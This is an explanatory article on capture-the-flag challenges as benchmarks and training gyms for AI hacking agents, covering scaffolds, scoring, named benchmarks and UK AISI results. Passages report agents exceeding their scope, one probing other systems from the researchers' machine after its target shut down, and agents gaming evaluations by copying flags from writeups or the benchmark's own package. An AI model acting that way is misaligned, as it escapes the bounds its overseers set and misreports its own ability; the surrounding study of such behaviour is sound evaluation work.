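# Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges for training and testing AI hacking skills

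## Capture-the-flag competitions and how AI agents take part in them

A capture-the-flag competition (CTF) is a computer-security contest in which players break into deliberately weakened programs, files and services. Breaking in reveals a hidden string of text, called a flag, which the player submits for points. The DEF CON hacking conference has had a CTF since 1996, and universities, companies, governments and volunteer teams now run contests year-round, some for schoolchildren and some for professionals.

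AI researchers adopted the format because a computer can check a flag instantly. They use CTF challenges (the individual puzzles) to measure how well language models hack and to train them to hack better. But a CTF challenge leaves out much of a real intrusion. An attacker has to find a way into a company's network, work out what is there and move from machine to machine, often without any clear sign of being on the right track. Environments that reproduce all of this are much harder to build than a collection of puzzles, and harder to train models in.

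### Formats, categories and archives

Most contests use the Jeopardy format, a board of separate challenges named after the television quiz. Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021), in *CTF Events*, a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describe how it works. For each challenge the player gets some files to download, the address of a server to attack, or both. The challenges rarely depend on one another, so a team can split up and take them in almost any order, and one team's success does not block anyone else. Five categories turn up nearly everywhere:

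- Web: the target is a website, often with a database behind it, and the flaw usually lies in the site's own pages and not in the server software underneath.
- Cryptography: the player gets an encrypted message, or access to a service that implements a cipher badly.
- Reverse engineering: the player gets a compiled program without its source code and has to work out what it does. The flag is somewhere inside.
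- Binary exploitation, or "pwn" in CTF slang: a program with a flaw, typically in how it handles memory, runs on a remote server, and the player has to craft input that makes it output the flag.
- Forensics: the player gets an unfamiliar piece of data, such as a corrupted file or a recording of network traffic, and has to find the flag in it.

Organisers can assign points to a challenge based on how hard they expect it to be, but many base the points on how many teams solve it, so a challenge that few teams solve ends up worth more. In one contest's listing on CTFtime, a site that tracks CTFs and ranks the teams, the web challenges alone range from 50 to 401 points.

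The attack-and-defence format is older and rarer. Each team controls servers running vulnerable services and must break into its opponents' servers while patching its own. Teams score points at regular intervals, usually only while their services stay up, since otherwise a team could defend itself by switching everything off. Janse van Rensburg and Baker consider this format closer to real security work than Jeopardy, but harder to organise and harder for beginners, because a strong team can lock everyone else out early and effectively end the contest.

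When a contest ends, players publish writeups, accounts of how they solved particular challenges. CTFtime's *WTF is CTF?* asks teams to post copies on the site because team websites tend to disappear, and because later players study from them. The challenges themselves survive too. pwn.college's *CTF Archive*, part of a free teaching platform run from Arizona State University, preserves challenges from contests between 2011 and 2026 and points to several other archives. So anyone who wants to test or train an AI model starts with well over a decade of problems, many with published solutions. (The published solutions are also a nuisance, since a model may have read them.)

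### A worked example

RSA is a widely used encryption method, and small RSA problems are common in beginners' cryptography. The public key consists of two numbers, n and e. To encrypt a message, written as a number, the sender raises it to the power e and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. The recipient decrypts it in the same way, using a secret number d in place of e. Because n is the product of two prime numbers, anyone who finds those primes can compute d and decrypt the message.

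Suppose that a challenge consists of n = 3233, e = 17 and the encrypted message 2790. A solution goes like this:

1. Factor n. The square root of 3233 is a little under 57, so one of the two primes must be smaller than that. There are only sixteen primes to try, and the last of them works: 3233 = 61 × 53.
2. Subtract one from each prime and multiply: 60 × 52 = 3120.
3. Find a number d such that 17 × d leaves remainder 1 on division by 3120. The answer is d = 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which is 15 × 3120 + 1.
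4. Raise 2790 to the power 2753 and take the remainder on division by 3233. The result is 65, the standard computer code for the letter A.

Step 1 would be infeasible with a real key, where n typically has 2,048 bits, or more than 600 decimal digits. Nobody has published a practical way to factor a well-chosen number of that size. A cryptography challenge therefore needs a deliberate weakness, which in this case is the tiny primes.

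The scoring computer makes one comparison, checking whether the letter the player submits matches the stored answer, A. This check doesn't involve RSA, and the player's method doesn't affect the score.

A single letter would be a poor flag, because a player could submit all 26 capitals, or encrypt each of them with the public key and see which one gives 2790. Real flags are longer, and they usually sit inside a published wrapper, such as the contest's name followed by braces, so that players can recognise them. Janse van Rensburg and Baker point out that some organisers use a phrase or a joke as the flag, and that players who have recovered half of it can sometimes guess the rest. A random string prevents this, and one with sixteen hexadecimal characters has about 18 billion billion possible values.

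Besides guessing a flag, players can often copy it from a writeup, because many challenges use the same flag for every player and every year. Generating a new flag for each copy of a challenge prevents this. Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) did this in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* with a challenge generator called Random-Crypto. It picks one of 50 types of cryptographic problem, draws new keys or other parameters, encrypts a random flag with them, and adds a short story written by a language model. An agent that has memorised the flag from one copy can't use it on the next, though it can still reuse a memorised method, which is arguably what learning cryptography consists of.

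### What happens when an AI system tries a challenge

A language model by itself only produces text. To attempt a CTF challenge, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and runs the commands it writes. An agent is a model working in a loop inside a scaffold, where it writes a command, reads the output and writes the next command.

An attempt at the RSA challenge above might start with the scaffold creating a container, which is an isolated software environment with its own files and tools, and putting the challenge files in it. The model receives the task text, which includes the three numbers, the flag format and a list of available tools. It writes a few lines of Python to factor 3233. The scaffold runs the code in the container and adds the output, 53 and 61, to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes code to compute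 d and decrypt the message, gets 65, and submits the letter A. A program called a verifier compares the submission with the stored flag, and the attempt ends. The full record of reasoning, commands and outputs is called the trajectory.

Harder challenges follow the same pattern but take many more rounds and involve many dead ends. A token budget usually stops an agent that is making no progress. It limits how many tokens (words or fragments of words) the model may read and write in one attempt. Muzsai and colleagues allowed their agent only 8,192 tokens and four rounds of code during training. When they tested models without tools, they allowed 4,096 tokens, and they report that this limit cut short the longer chains of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model.

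Agents also fail in ways a human player would find odd. The small model that Muzsai and colleagues trained, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, often wrote good code but then made up an answer without waiting for the code to run. This ended the attempt, even when the code would have printed the right flag. An exact check on the flag is useful here because a made-up answer earns no points, however confident it sounds.

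Scaffolds have become more elaborate than a single loop. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026), a blog post by a security researcher who plays CTFs, describes systems in which one model plans, others run commands and another checks whether the evidence supports the claimed result. Some systems run several models on the same challenge at once, each in its own container, and pass useful discoveries between them.

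Because a model's output varies from one run to the next, researchers usually give it several attempts and report pass@k, the share of challenges it solves at least once in k independent attempts. The score can rise sharply with k. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has about a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of solving it at least once in eight. Muzsai and colleagues gave o3 eight attempts at each of 50 challenges, with Python available. It solved 92% of them at least once but only 38% at least five times. Without Python its pass@8 was 32%, so most of the 92% seems to have come from being able to run code, although the runs with Python also had twice the token budget.

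### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and gyms

Supervised fine-tuning is one of two common ways to train a model further so that it gets better at solving capture-the-flag challenges. It uses worked examples, such as trajectories that ended in a correct flag, and adjusts the model's weights to make the step in the example more probable in the same situation.

Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts instead. Its standard terms fit a CTF attempt quite well. The state is the condition of the container at a given moment, including its files, running programs and stored data. An action is a command or the submission of a flag. The observation is the output that comes back, which normally reveals only a small part of the state. The reward is a number that scores what the agent did. A reset returns the container to its starting condition, so that changes made in one attempt don't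 affect the next. After a batch of attempts, the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make the better-rewarded behaviour more likely.

In the training runs of Muzsai and colleagues, the agent made eight attempts at each of four challenges per step, and the algorithm evaluated each attempt relative to the others at the same challenge. A correct flag earned a reward of 1. The agent could also earn 0.5 for code that ran without an error, 0.2 for a properly formed request to run code and 0.1 for an answer in the right format.

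A set of CTF challenges can serve as a benchmark or as a gym. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring models, and running it leaves the model unchanged. A gym is an environment that researchers can reset, run many thousands of times and score automatically, using the scores to update the model's weights. Both may use identical software, but researchers can't train and test a model on the same challenges, because a high score may then only reflect memory. This is why Random-Crypto has 5,000 generated challenges for training and a separate set of 50 hand-validated ones for testing.

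### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to language-model agents

Automated systems competed in CTFs before language models could write code. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a CTF with no human players, in Las Vegas. Seven systems had to find flaws in previously unseen programs, prove the flaws by exploiting them, and patch their own copies of the programs. A system could lose points if its patch broke a program. Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the first prize of $2 million and then played against human teams in DEF CON's CTF.

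The seven systems did not rely on language models but combined techniques such as fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what crashes it) and symbolic execution (working out mathematically which inputs lead to which part of the code). DARPA had the programs written for a stripped-down operating system, which made automated analysis much easier. A system like Mayhem could not have read the description of a web challenge and decided what to try. Language models can, but Shapira notes that the strongest current agents still use the older tools for demanding analysis.

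DARPA's successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, moved to real open-source software. According to Shapira's account of the 2025 final, seven systems that combined language models with the older techniques searched more than 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, as well as 18 real ones.

Meanwhile, agents had started to enter ordinary CTFs. In March 2025, the research group Palisade and Hack The Box, which runs a hacking-practice platform, held a contest of 20 challenges, mostly cryptography and reverse engineering. Four of the seven AI agents each solved 19. The same agents did far worse in a broader Hack The Box contest, where the best of them solved 20 of 62. Shapira reports both results and also describes a 2026 contest at the BSidesSF security conference, where a system from the company Veria Labs solved all 52 challenges and finished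 first of 688 teams. Fifteen other teams also got the maximum score, so its first place depended partly on the tie-break.

Agents have had more trouble in attack-and-defence contests. For *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches on Hack The Box between two AI teams. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both built on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The teams received identical machines, and each match lasted 15 minutes. Flags were worth up to 300 points and uptime up to 200. Twelve matches ended in a draw, most often because neither team captured a flag and every service stayed up.

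The defenders on 25 of the 46 teams patched at least one flaw, while the attackers on 13 got into the opposing machine. This apparent advantage for defence shrinks under stricter definitions. Only 11 teams patched something and kept their services fully available, and only 7 of those also kept the opponent out. On either stricter count, Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between attack and defence. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the scaffold used in the experiment, and 15 minutes is very little time, so the matches are better evidence about how to score defence than about which side AI favours.

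DEF CON's CTF barred fully or mainly autonomous teams from its 2026 qualifying round but let human players use language models as long as the humans directed the work. Each team had to declare itself "No AI", "Low AI" or "Human-Led AI", and the public scoreboard showed the label beside the team's name.

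## CTF challenges as benchmarks for AI hacking

Contest organisers usually need a challenge to work for a weekend, but researchers comparing AI models need it to work for years, on other people's computers, and identically for every model. Preparing a challenge for this takes a lot of work, and the researchers' choices can change the scores a great deal.

### Turning a challenge into a benchmark item

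Building a benchmark from past CTF challenges starts with recovering their files. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska et al., 2024) started with 568 challenges from CSAW, New York University's annual security competition. Some of the older ones ran only with outdated software package versions, and files could have gone missing since the contest. By publication, the researchers had checked 200 challenges by hand.

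Many challenges also need a server for the player to attack. Shao and colleagues packaged each server as a ready-made container so that later users don't have to rebuild it from old instructions. They also tested that an agent could connect to each server. Each challenge has a file with its name, description, network address and correct flag. The model receives everything in that file except the flag, and only the challenge files that the human players received.

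The flag can also leak through the files given to the player. In many challenges, the player receives a copy of the vulnerable program to study and then attacks another copy on the server. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) puts a dummy flag in the player's copy and the real one only on the server, since otherwise an agent could find the real flag by searching its own files.

Someone then has to confirm that the challenge is still solvable, because a broken challenge and a very hard one both produce a score of zero. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every task, and an automated check runs the scripts to confirm that the tasks still build and the solutions still work. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found that 12 of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF, an older benchmark, relied on internet resources that were no longer available.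 Two more required the agent to look at images, and one relied on a website that had changed since the benchmark's creators stored the flag. Turtayev's team dropped all 15. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) dropped only 10, so percentages reported for InterCode-CTF can refer to different sets of tasks.

Finally, the researchers fix the test conditions, such as the tools, the number of commands, the token budget and the number of attempts, and decide what happens after a wrong answer. In Cybench, an attempt ends with the agent's first submission, while *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) lets an agent keep working and try again after a wrong flag. Cybench's scoring is more lenient in another way, because it gives full credit if the real flag appears in the output of one of the agent's commands, even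 if the agent never submits it.

### InterCode-CTF

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) is a framework for testing models on programming tasks where they can run code and react to the result. One of its datasets, InterCode-CTF, has 100 challenges from picoCTF, a contest and practice platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students. The only difficulty ratings are the points picoCTF's organisers assigned, but Zhang and colleagues note that the benchmark's creators took an average of just 3.5 minutes to solve each task.

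GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in the creators' own test. Half of those 40 were "general skills" tasks, which made up a third of the set. It solved only 4 of the 19 cryptography tasks and none of the 4 binary exploitation tasks. In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 tasks it used. Later that year, a scaffold called EnIGMA, which gave a language model interactive tools, solved 72 of the 100.

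In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade reported solving 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%. They had dropped 15 other tasks. If those counted as failures, their score would be 81%, so the reported percentages overstate the improvement over EnIGMA.

More interestingly, they achieved most of their gains without a better model. GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt and at most ten commands per task. They then let the agent see its full history, installed the tools it kept trying to use, had it write down its reasoning before each command, added a planning step, raised the limit to 30 rounds and allowed five attempts. With these fairly ordinary changes, GPT-4o solved 79. The last two of the 81 came from using o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, for the planning step. Some of the earlier failures had little to do with hacking, because the agent had found the flag but had no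 rounds left to submit it.

The low scores of 2023 and early 2024 were therefore partly due to the scaffolds. Turtayev and colleagues conclude that earlier studies underestimated what the models could do, and their GPT-4o comparison supports this well. But they also report that an agent sometimes submitted flags from other tasks, a possible sign of contamination.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve so much of it that it is no longer useful for comparing them. InterCode-CTF reached that point with 2024 models but still works for testing weaker ones. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, from September 2026, uses it to test small language models that run on local hardware.

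### NYU CTF Bench

NYU CTF Bench contains 200 challenges, aimed at university students, from CSAW's qualifying rounds and finals between 2017 and 2023. About half are cryptography or reverse engineering challenges, and only 15 are forensics. Difficulty is again measured in points, from 1 to 500, which the challenge authors assigned by judgement.

Shao and colleagues tested five models and counted a challenge as solved if any of five attempts succeeded (pass@5). Based on their percentages by category, GPT-4 solved 10 of the 200 challenges, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 solved 8 each. The two open-weight models, Mixtral and LLaMA 3, solved none.

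The models failed in different ways. Claude 3 gave up in 53% of its failed attempts and ran out of rounds in most of the others. GPT-3.5, which could hold less text in memory, hit its token limit in a quarter of its failures. GPT-4 rarely hit its limit. It submitted a wrong answer about as often as it ran out of rounds.

Because CSAW publishes its results, Shao and colleagues could also compare the models with human teams. Claude 3 earned 1,500 points on the 2022 final's challenges, above the human median of 1,321, but none on the 2023 final's. A single challenge can be worth 500 points, so a score of 1,500 can take as few as three solves. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2023 challenges appeared after the model's training data ended, which raises the possibility that the data included solutions to the 2022 challenges.

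It is unclear whether NYU CTF Bench is saturated. Turtayev and colleagues named it as one of the harder replacements for InterCode-CTF, which they declared saturated. A 2023 model's score of 5% doesn't show how many of the challenges 2026 models still can't solve, and a high score now would be difficult to interpret because every challenge is at least three years old.

### Cybench

Zhang and colleagues wanted harder tasks and a less subjective measure of difficulty. They took 40 challenges from four professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024. They measured difficulty by first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve the challenge in the original contest. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

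First-solve times are measured rather than guessed, but they are still rough. The fastest team will usually be faster in a contest with many strong entrants than in a small one, and teams don't always start on every challenge right away. Zhang and colleagues warn against comparing times across contests.

First-solve time predicted well which tasks the tested models could solve. The agents solved 73% of the tasks with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes at least once, and never solved a harder one without help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%), followed by GPT-4o with 5. Each model had one attempt of up to 15 rounds per task and could see only its last three exchanges.

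Scaffolds made a difference here too, but their effect varied by model. Zhang and colleagues gave the two strongest models three attempts per task with different sets of tools. With a persistent terminal, in which a program can keep running between commands, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 17.5% to 20%, while GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 10%. The benchmark has 40 tasks, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more task and GPT-4o solved three fewer.

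Cybench became a standard test. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, describe it as widely adopted by AI companies, and they include 38 of its 40 tasks in their own collection. (That collection also has a simpler set of 23 challenges, which they already call saturated.)

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives more recent Cybench scores (pass@10) for four open-weight models. Code World Model, the subject of the report, solved 25% of the tasks, and all four models scored between 17% and 27%. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, sometimes gave general advice on how to solve a challenge instead of solving it. Such attempts score zero, so the benchmark partly measures whether a model will attempt the task.

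The report is wrong to treat these scores as evidence of the limits of frontier models, because all four models date from 2025 and none was close to the strongest available by the time of the report. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of a separate set of challenges that the UK government rates as expert-level. A model like that would likely leave little of Cybench unsolved, so the benchmark is probably at or near saturation for the strongest models, although it can still separate weaker ones.

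### Giving credit for partial progress

When only captured flags count, an agent that was one command away from the flag scores zero, the same as an agent that never found the server. If models fail most tasks, as they did on Cybench in 2024, their scores leave out most of what the test could show about their abilities.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by splitting each task into subtasks with short answers. One challenge has a login page protected by one-time passwords. Its five subtasks are to identify the file with the account details, the file with the flaw, the faulty operator in the code, the type of value that gets past the check, and finally the flag. GPT-4o captured the flag but scored 4/5 because it got the second subtask wrong.

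Partial credit can change the ranking of models. Without help, OpenAI's o1-preview captured 4 of the 40 flags and Claude 3.5 Sonnet captured 7, but o1-preview had the best subtask score, at 46.8% against Claude's 43.9%. Subtask scores measure performance with guidance, because the questions also serve as hints. For example, an agent told that a file contains a password flaw can search for it.

Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, avoid giving hints by grading the agent's steps after the attempt is over. Their benchmark, DeepRed, has ten challenges, each a complete virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). The agent works from a second virtual machine on the same private network. For each challenge, the researchers used a public writeup to list checkpoints, such as getting a first login or gaining administrator rights.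 An agent earns credit for each checkpoint it reaches, whichever tools it used.

To see how this works, consider an invented challenge with eight checkpoints and two runs that both fail to get the flag:

| Checkpoint | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the web server | yes | yes |
| Find the vulnerable page | yes | yes |
| Run a command on the machine | yes | no |
| Recover a user's password | yes | no |
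| Log in as that user | yes | no |
| Find the misconfigured program | no | no |
| Obtain administrator rights | no | no |
| Read the flag | no | no |
| **Credit** | **5/8 = 62.5%** | **2/8 = 25%** |

All-or-nothing scoring gives both runs zero. Checkpoints show that Run A got into the machine and Run B didn't. But the percentages depend on how finely the researchers divided the work. If they had counted the third, fourth and fifth checkpoints as one, Run A would have 3/6, or 50%, and Run B would have 2/6, or 33%, for the same behaviour.

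Someone also has to decide which checkpoints an agent reached, and a trajectory can be very long. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had two people label each of 60 trajectories, which took several hours per trajectory at first and later just under one hour. They then tried to automate the labelling by having one language model summarise the trajectory and another judge the summary against the list of checkpoints.

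They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If two raters agree on 90% of the labels but would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. The correction matters here because agents miss most checkpoints, so a judge that labeled every checkpoint "not reached" would agree with people most of the time.

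The human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78. The best pair of models, Gemini 3 Flash as summariser and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, agreed with the humans almost as well, at 0.72. Agreement depended heavily on the summariser. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, kappa was below zero for every judge, presumably because the summaries had lost or distorted the evidence.

DeepRed's challenges are of low to moderate difficulty, but in preliminary tests no agent completed any of them. All-or-nothing scoring would have given every model a score of zero. When scored by checkpoints, the ten models ranged from 5% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Nano to 35% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and the other eight fell between 12% and 22%. Each figure is an average over the ten challenges, with three runs per challenge.

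The agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of their 60 allowed steps. After that they tended to get lost, repeating commands that had already failed or starting over. Some gained access as an ordinary user and searched for the flag without trying to become an administrator. They did better on challenges with a familiar pattern, in which a website flaw was followed by a standard way of gaining more rights, than on ones with unusual clues.

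Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded any model that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, and they used the same simple scaffold for all the models they tested, so AI agents in 2026 may have been capable of more than the 35% suggests. The early checkpoints are also often the easy ones, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that the best agent had done a third of the work needed to reach the flag.

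In one DeepRed run, the target machine shut down and the agent carried on from the researchers' own computer, scanning the local network and probing other systems until the researchers stopped it.

*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) proposes another measure of partial success, the CTF Competency Index, which scores how closely an agent's solution matches a reference solution written by people. A language model called CTFJudge reads the agent's trajectory and evaluates each step. If the reference solution for the invented challenge followed the eight checkpoints above, Run A would match more of it than Run B and should score higher, although the scores might not be exactly 62.5% and 25%. The researchers, several of whom worked on NYU CTF Bench, also released CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges for quicker and cheaper tests.

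Any measure based on a human solution can penalise an agent that finds a different one. Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each route, but say that their ten challenges have only one route each. For harder challenges, it may be difficult to know in advance how many routes there are.

### The UK AI Security Institute's private suite

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, does not publish its own CTF tasks. Models are therefore less likely to have seen the answers in training, but outsiders can't check the tasks for faults like those in InterCode-CTF.

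Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the suite has 95 tasks in four tiers, which AISI calls technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI built the advanced tasks with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. These tasks include finding ways to exploit memory flaws, breaking cryptography and analysing malware with disguised code.

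No model solved an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview solved them in 73% of its attempts. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that the model's success rate on apprentice tasks is above 85%.

The small gap between those two figures, from tiers so far apart, may partly reflect different test conditions. AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two lower tiers and up to 50 million on the two upper ones. It ran every task five times and averaged the results, which is stricter than pass@10, the measure behind the 2026 Cybench scores.

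In AISI's later report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview averaged 68.6% on the expert tasks of the advanced suite, slightly below the earlier 73%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%. AISI may have changed the set of tasks between the two reports or run the model again. It also received a newer version of Mythos Preview after the first report, but that version performed better on AISI's cyber tests, so it probably doesn't explain the lower score.

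Chance alone could also explain the difference. If the expert tier had 20 tasks (the real number may differ) with five runs each, the drop from 73% to 68.6% would be four or five runs out of 100. With a true success rate of about 70%, the standard error, a measure of how far a result typically differs from the true rate by chance, would be about 4.6 percentage points. It would be larger if runs at the same task tended to succeed or fail together, as they usually do. GPT-5.5's lead of 2.8 points is therefore weak evidence that it is better at hacking.

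Some of AISI's tasks are already too easy to measure further progress by the strongest models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI in May 2026, includes results for the six tasks that would take a human expert longest, at over eight hours each. With only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with the same token limit, and also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

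The same models still failed about 30% of their attempts at expert tasks. This is probably partly because a task can take a person all day just because it is laborious, while a shorter one may depend on an insight the model doesn't have. AISI similarly says that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit partly so that it can compare new models with old ones, though it acknowledges that the limit understates what the new ones can do. It says that without the limit, success rates are too high to estimate how long a task has to be before the models start to fail. Whether AISI's suite counts as saturated therefore depends partly on the token budget.

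More recent AISI results mostly take other forms. A 2026 comparison on AISI's blog measured how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on AISI's cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's newest cyber report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), concerns a simulated network that an agent has to take over from start to finish. AISI had explained the reason for this shift in its Mythos Preview report, where it said that even expert-level CTF tasks test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can require dozens of connected steps across several machines.

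## What a CTF score does and does not show

A high score on a CTF benchmark looks like evidence that a model can hack. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. The agent got its flags by finding and exploiting the weakness in each challenge.
2. The challenges are a fair sample of what attackers do.
3. Knowing that a target contains a solvable bug doesn't change the task much.
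4. The test setup lets the model show what it can do.

If an agent copied its flags, or if the challenges leave out the hard parts of an attack, the CTF score makes the model look better at hacking than it is. A bad setup makes the model look worse than it is.

### Where the flags come from

A model may have read the solution to a challenge during training, which is contamination. An agent with web access can also look up the solution during the test. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) call this cheating in *CTFusion*. They measured it by adding web search to D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which one model plans and another carries out the plan, and running it with three models on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. With web search, the share of challenges solved rose from 12.59% to 24.07%.

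That is 62 more solves, and the logs contained 71 cases of cheating, so cheating could account for the whole improvement. In 63 cases the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other 8 it followed a writeup. For one challenge, it installed the benchmark's own Python package, which contains all the flags, and printed the one it needed. The instructions did encourage this to some extent, because they told the agent to begin every attempt with a web search. (Human players search the web too, but during a contest there is usually no solution to find.)

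Blocking web access stops this kind of cheating but doesn't help with contamination. To test for contamination, Lee and colleagues told two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the challenge and to rely only on reasoning. Solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is weak evidence, because a model can't forget something on request, and the instruction may also have kept it from using legitimate security knowledge.

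A better test uses challenges that have no published solutions yet, such as those in live contests. CTFusion is a system for entering agents in these contests. Separate accounts would clutter the public scoreboard, but with a shared account, each agent would see which challenges the others had solved. CTFusion therefore enters the agents as a single team and puts a program between them and the contest server. The program shows each agent only its own progress. It forwards the first correct flag for each challenge to the server and checks later submissions itself.

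Researchers entered AI agents in five live CTF contests in July and August 2025. The agents used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two scaffolds, D-CIPHER and EnIGMA. On average, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges within three attempts, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench.

Contamination probably explains some of this gap, but so may difficulty. CTFtime gives each contest a weight, which is a rough guide to its difficulty. The live contests had an average weight of 39.64, against 31.64 for the contests behind NYU CTF Bench. Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the two causes. They also found that the three models ranked in the same order on the benchmark as in the live contests. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who only wants to rank models, although the orders of three models would match by chance one time in six.

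Another approach is to look at what the agent did before the flag appeared. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the trajectories of six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks. For each attempt, they located the first step that exploited the target and the first appearance of the flag. They counted a flag as the result of an attack only if it came from the target after the exploit. Two language models labelled the steps independently, and people reviewed every case in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning.

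The agents recovered 1,056 flags:

| How the agent got the flag | Share |
|---|---|
| By an attack visible in the trajectory | 72.9% |
| By working it out in its reasoning, as confirmed by a person | 10.9% |
| With neither kind of support | 16.2% |

In 151 of the unsupported cases, the target exposed the flag without the agent demonstrating an attack. Only 17 involved a flag that the agent had remembered or looked up. Careless challenge design was therefore the more common problem, at least for these models and benchmarks. The unsupported share was 8.6% on CTFTiny, the set of 50 challenges for quick tests, and 31.0% on Cybench.

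The small number of remembered flags doesn't show that contamination is rare. If an agent remembers the method from a writeup and carries it out on the target, its trajectory looks like any other successful attack. Live contests can guard against this. Even in a new challenge, though, the flag may be exposed, and checking trajectories can reveal that.

Two of the shortcuts began with a technical fault. On a Cybench web challenge, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target website, so it found the organisers' public repository and copied the flag from the writeup. On an InterCode-CTF challenge, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the program it needed, so it called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. Under ordinary scoring, an agent that reported either fault instead of taking the shortcut would have got zero.

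When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for flags with a visible attack, each model's score fell by roughly 17 to 23 percentage points. The models' ranking also changed, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. But this rule is too strict, because it rejects flags that the agent legitimately worked out in its reasoning, for example by solving the small RSA problem with mental arithmetic.

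Shortcuts are hard to detect automatically. A simple detector that looked for keywords in the command that produced the flag marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags as suspicious, but also 28.2% of those with a visible attack. The full method did much better. Security researchers who checked a sample agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts that a solve was genuine and 86.7% of its verdicts that the agent hadn't demonstrated an exploit.

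Most of the flags in this study therefore had support, so it is roughly right to assume that these models earned their flags. That assumption is much less safe for an agent with open web access, or for Cybench, where almost a third of the flags had no support.

### What the puzzles leave out

Contest organisers choose challenges that are fun and fit into a weekend, and benchmarks inherit their choices. The success rates by category that Lee and colleagues report imply the following mix for the 180 challenges they used from NYU CTF Bench:

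| Category | Challenges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 50 | 28% |
| Reverse engineering | 47 | 26% |
| Binary exploitation | 34 | 19% |
| Miscellaneous | 20 | 11% |
| Web | 15 | 8% |
| Forensics | 14 | 8% |

InterCode-CTF puts more weight on "general skills". Neither benchmark closely resembles the work of real attackers. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks that links web applications to nearly 44% of security incidents. Incidents and challenges aren't directly comparable, but 8% of challenges is a small share for such a common target. Cryptography is the largest category, even though an attacker who can steal a password rarely needs to break a cipher.

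The challenges also end early. In the trajectories that Milner and colleagues studied, agents spent 52% of their steps exploring the target, 19% analysing its weaknesses, 15% exploiting them and less than 2% on anything after the exploit. In a real intrusion, an attacker would start looking around the network after the exploit.

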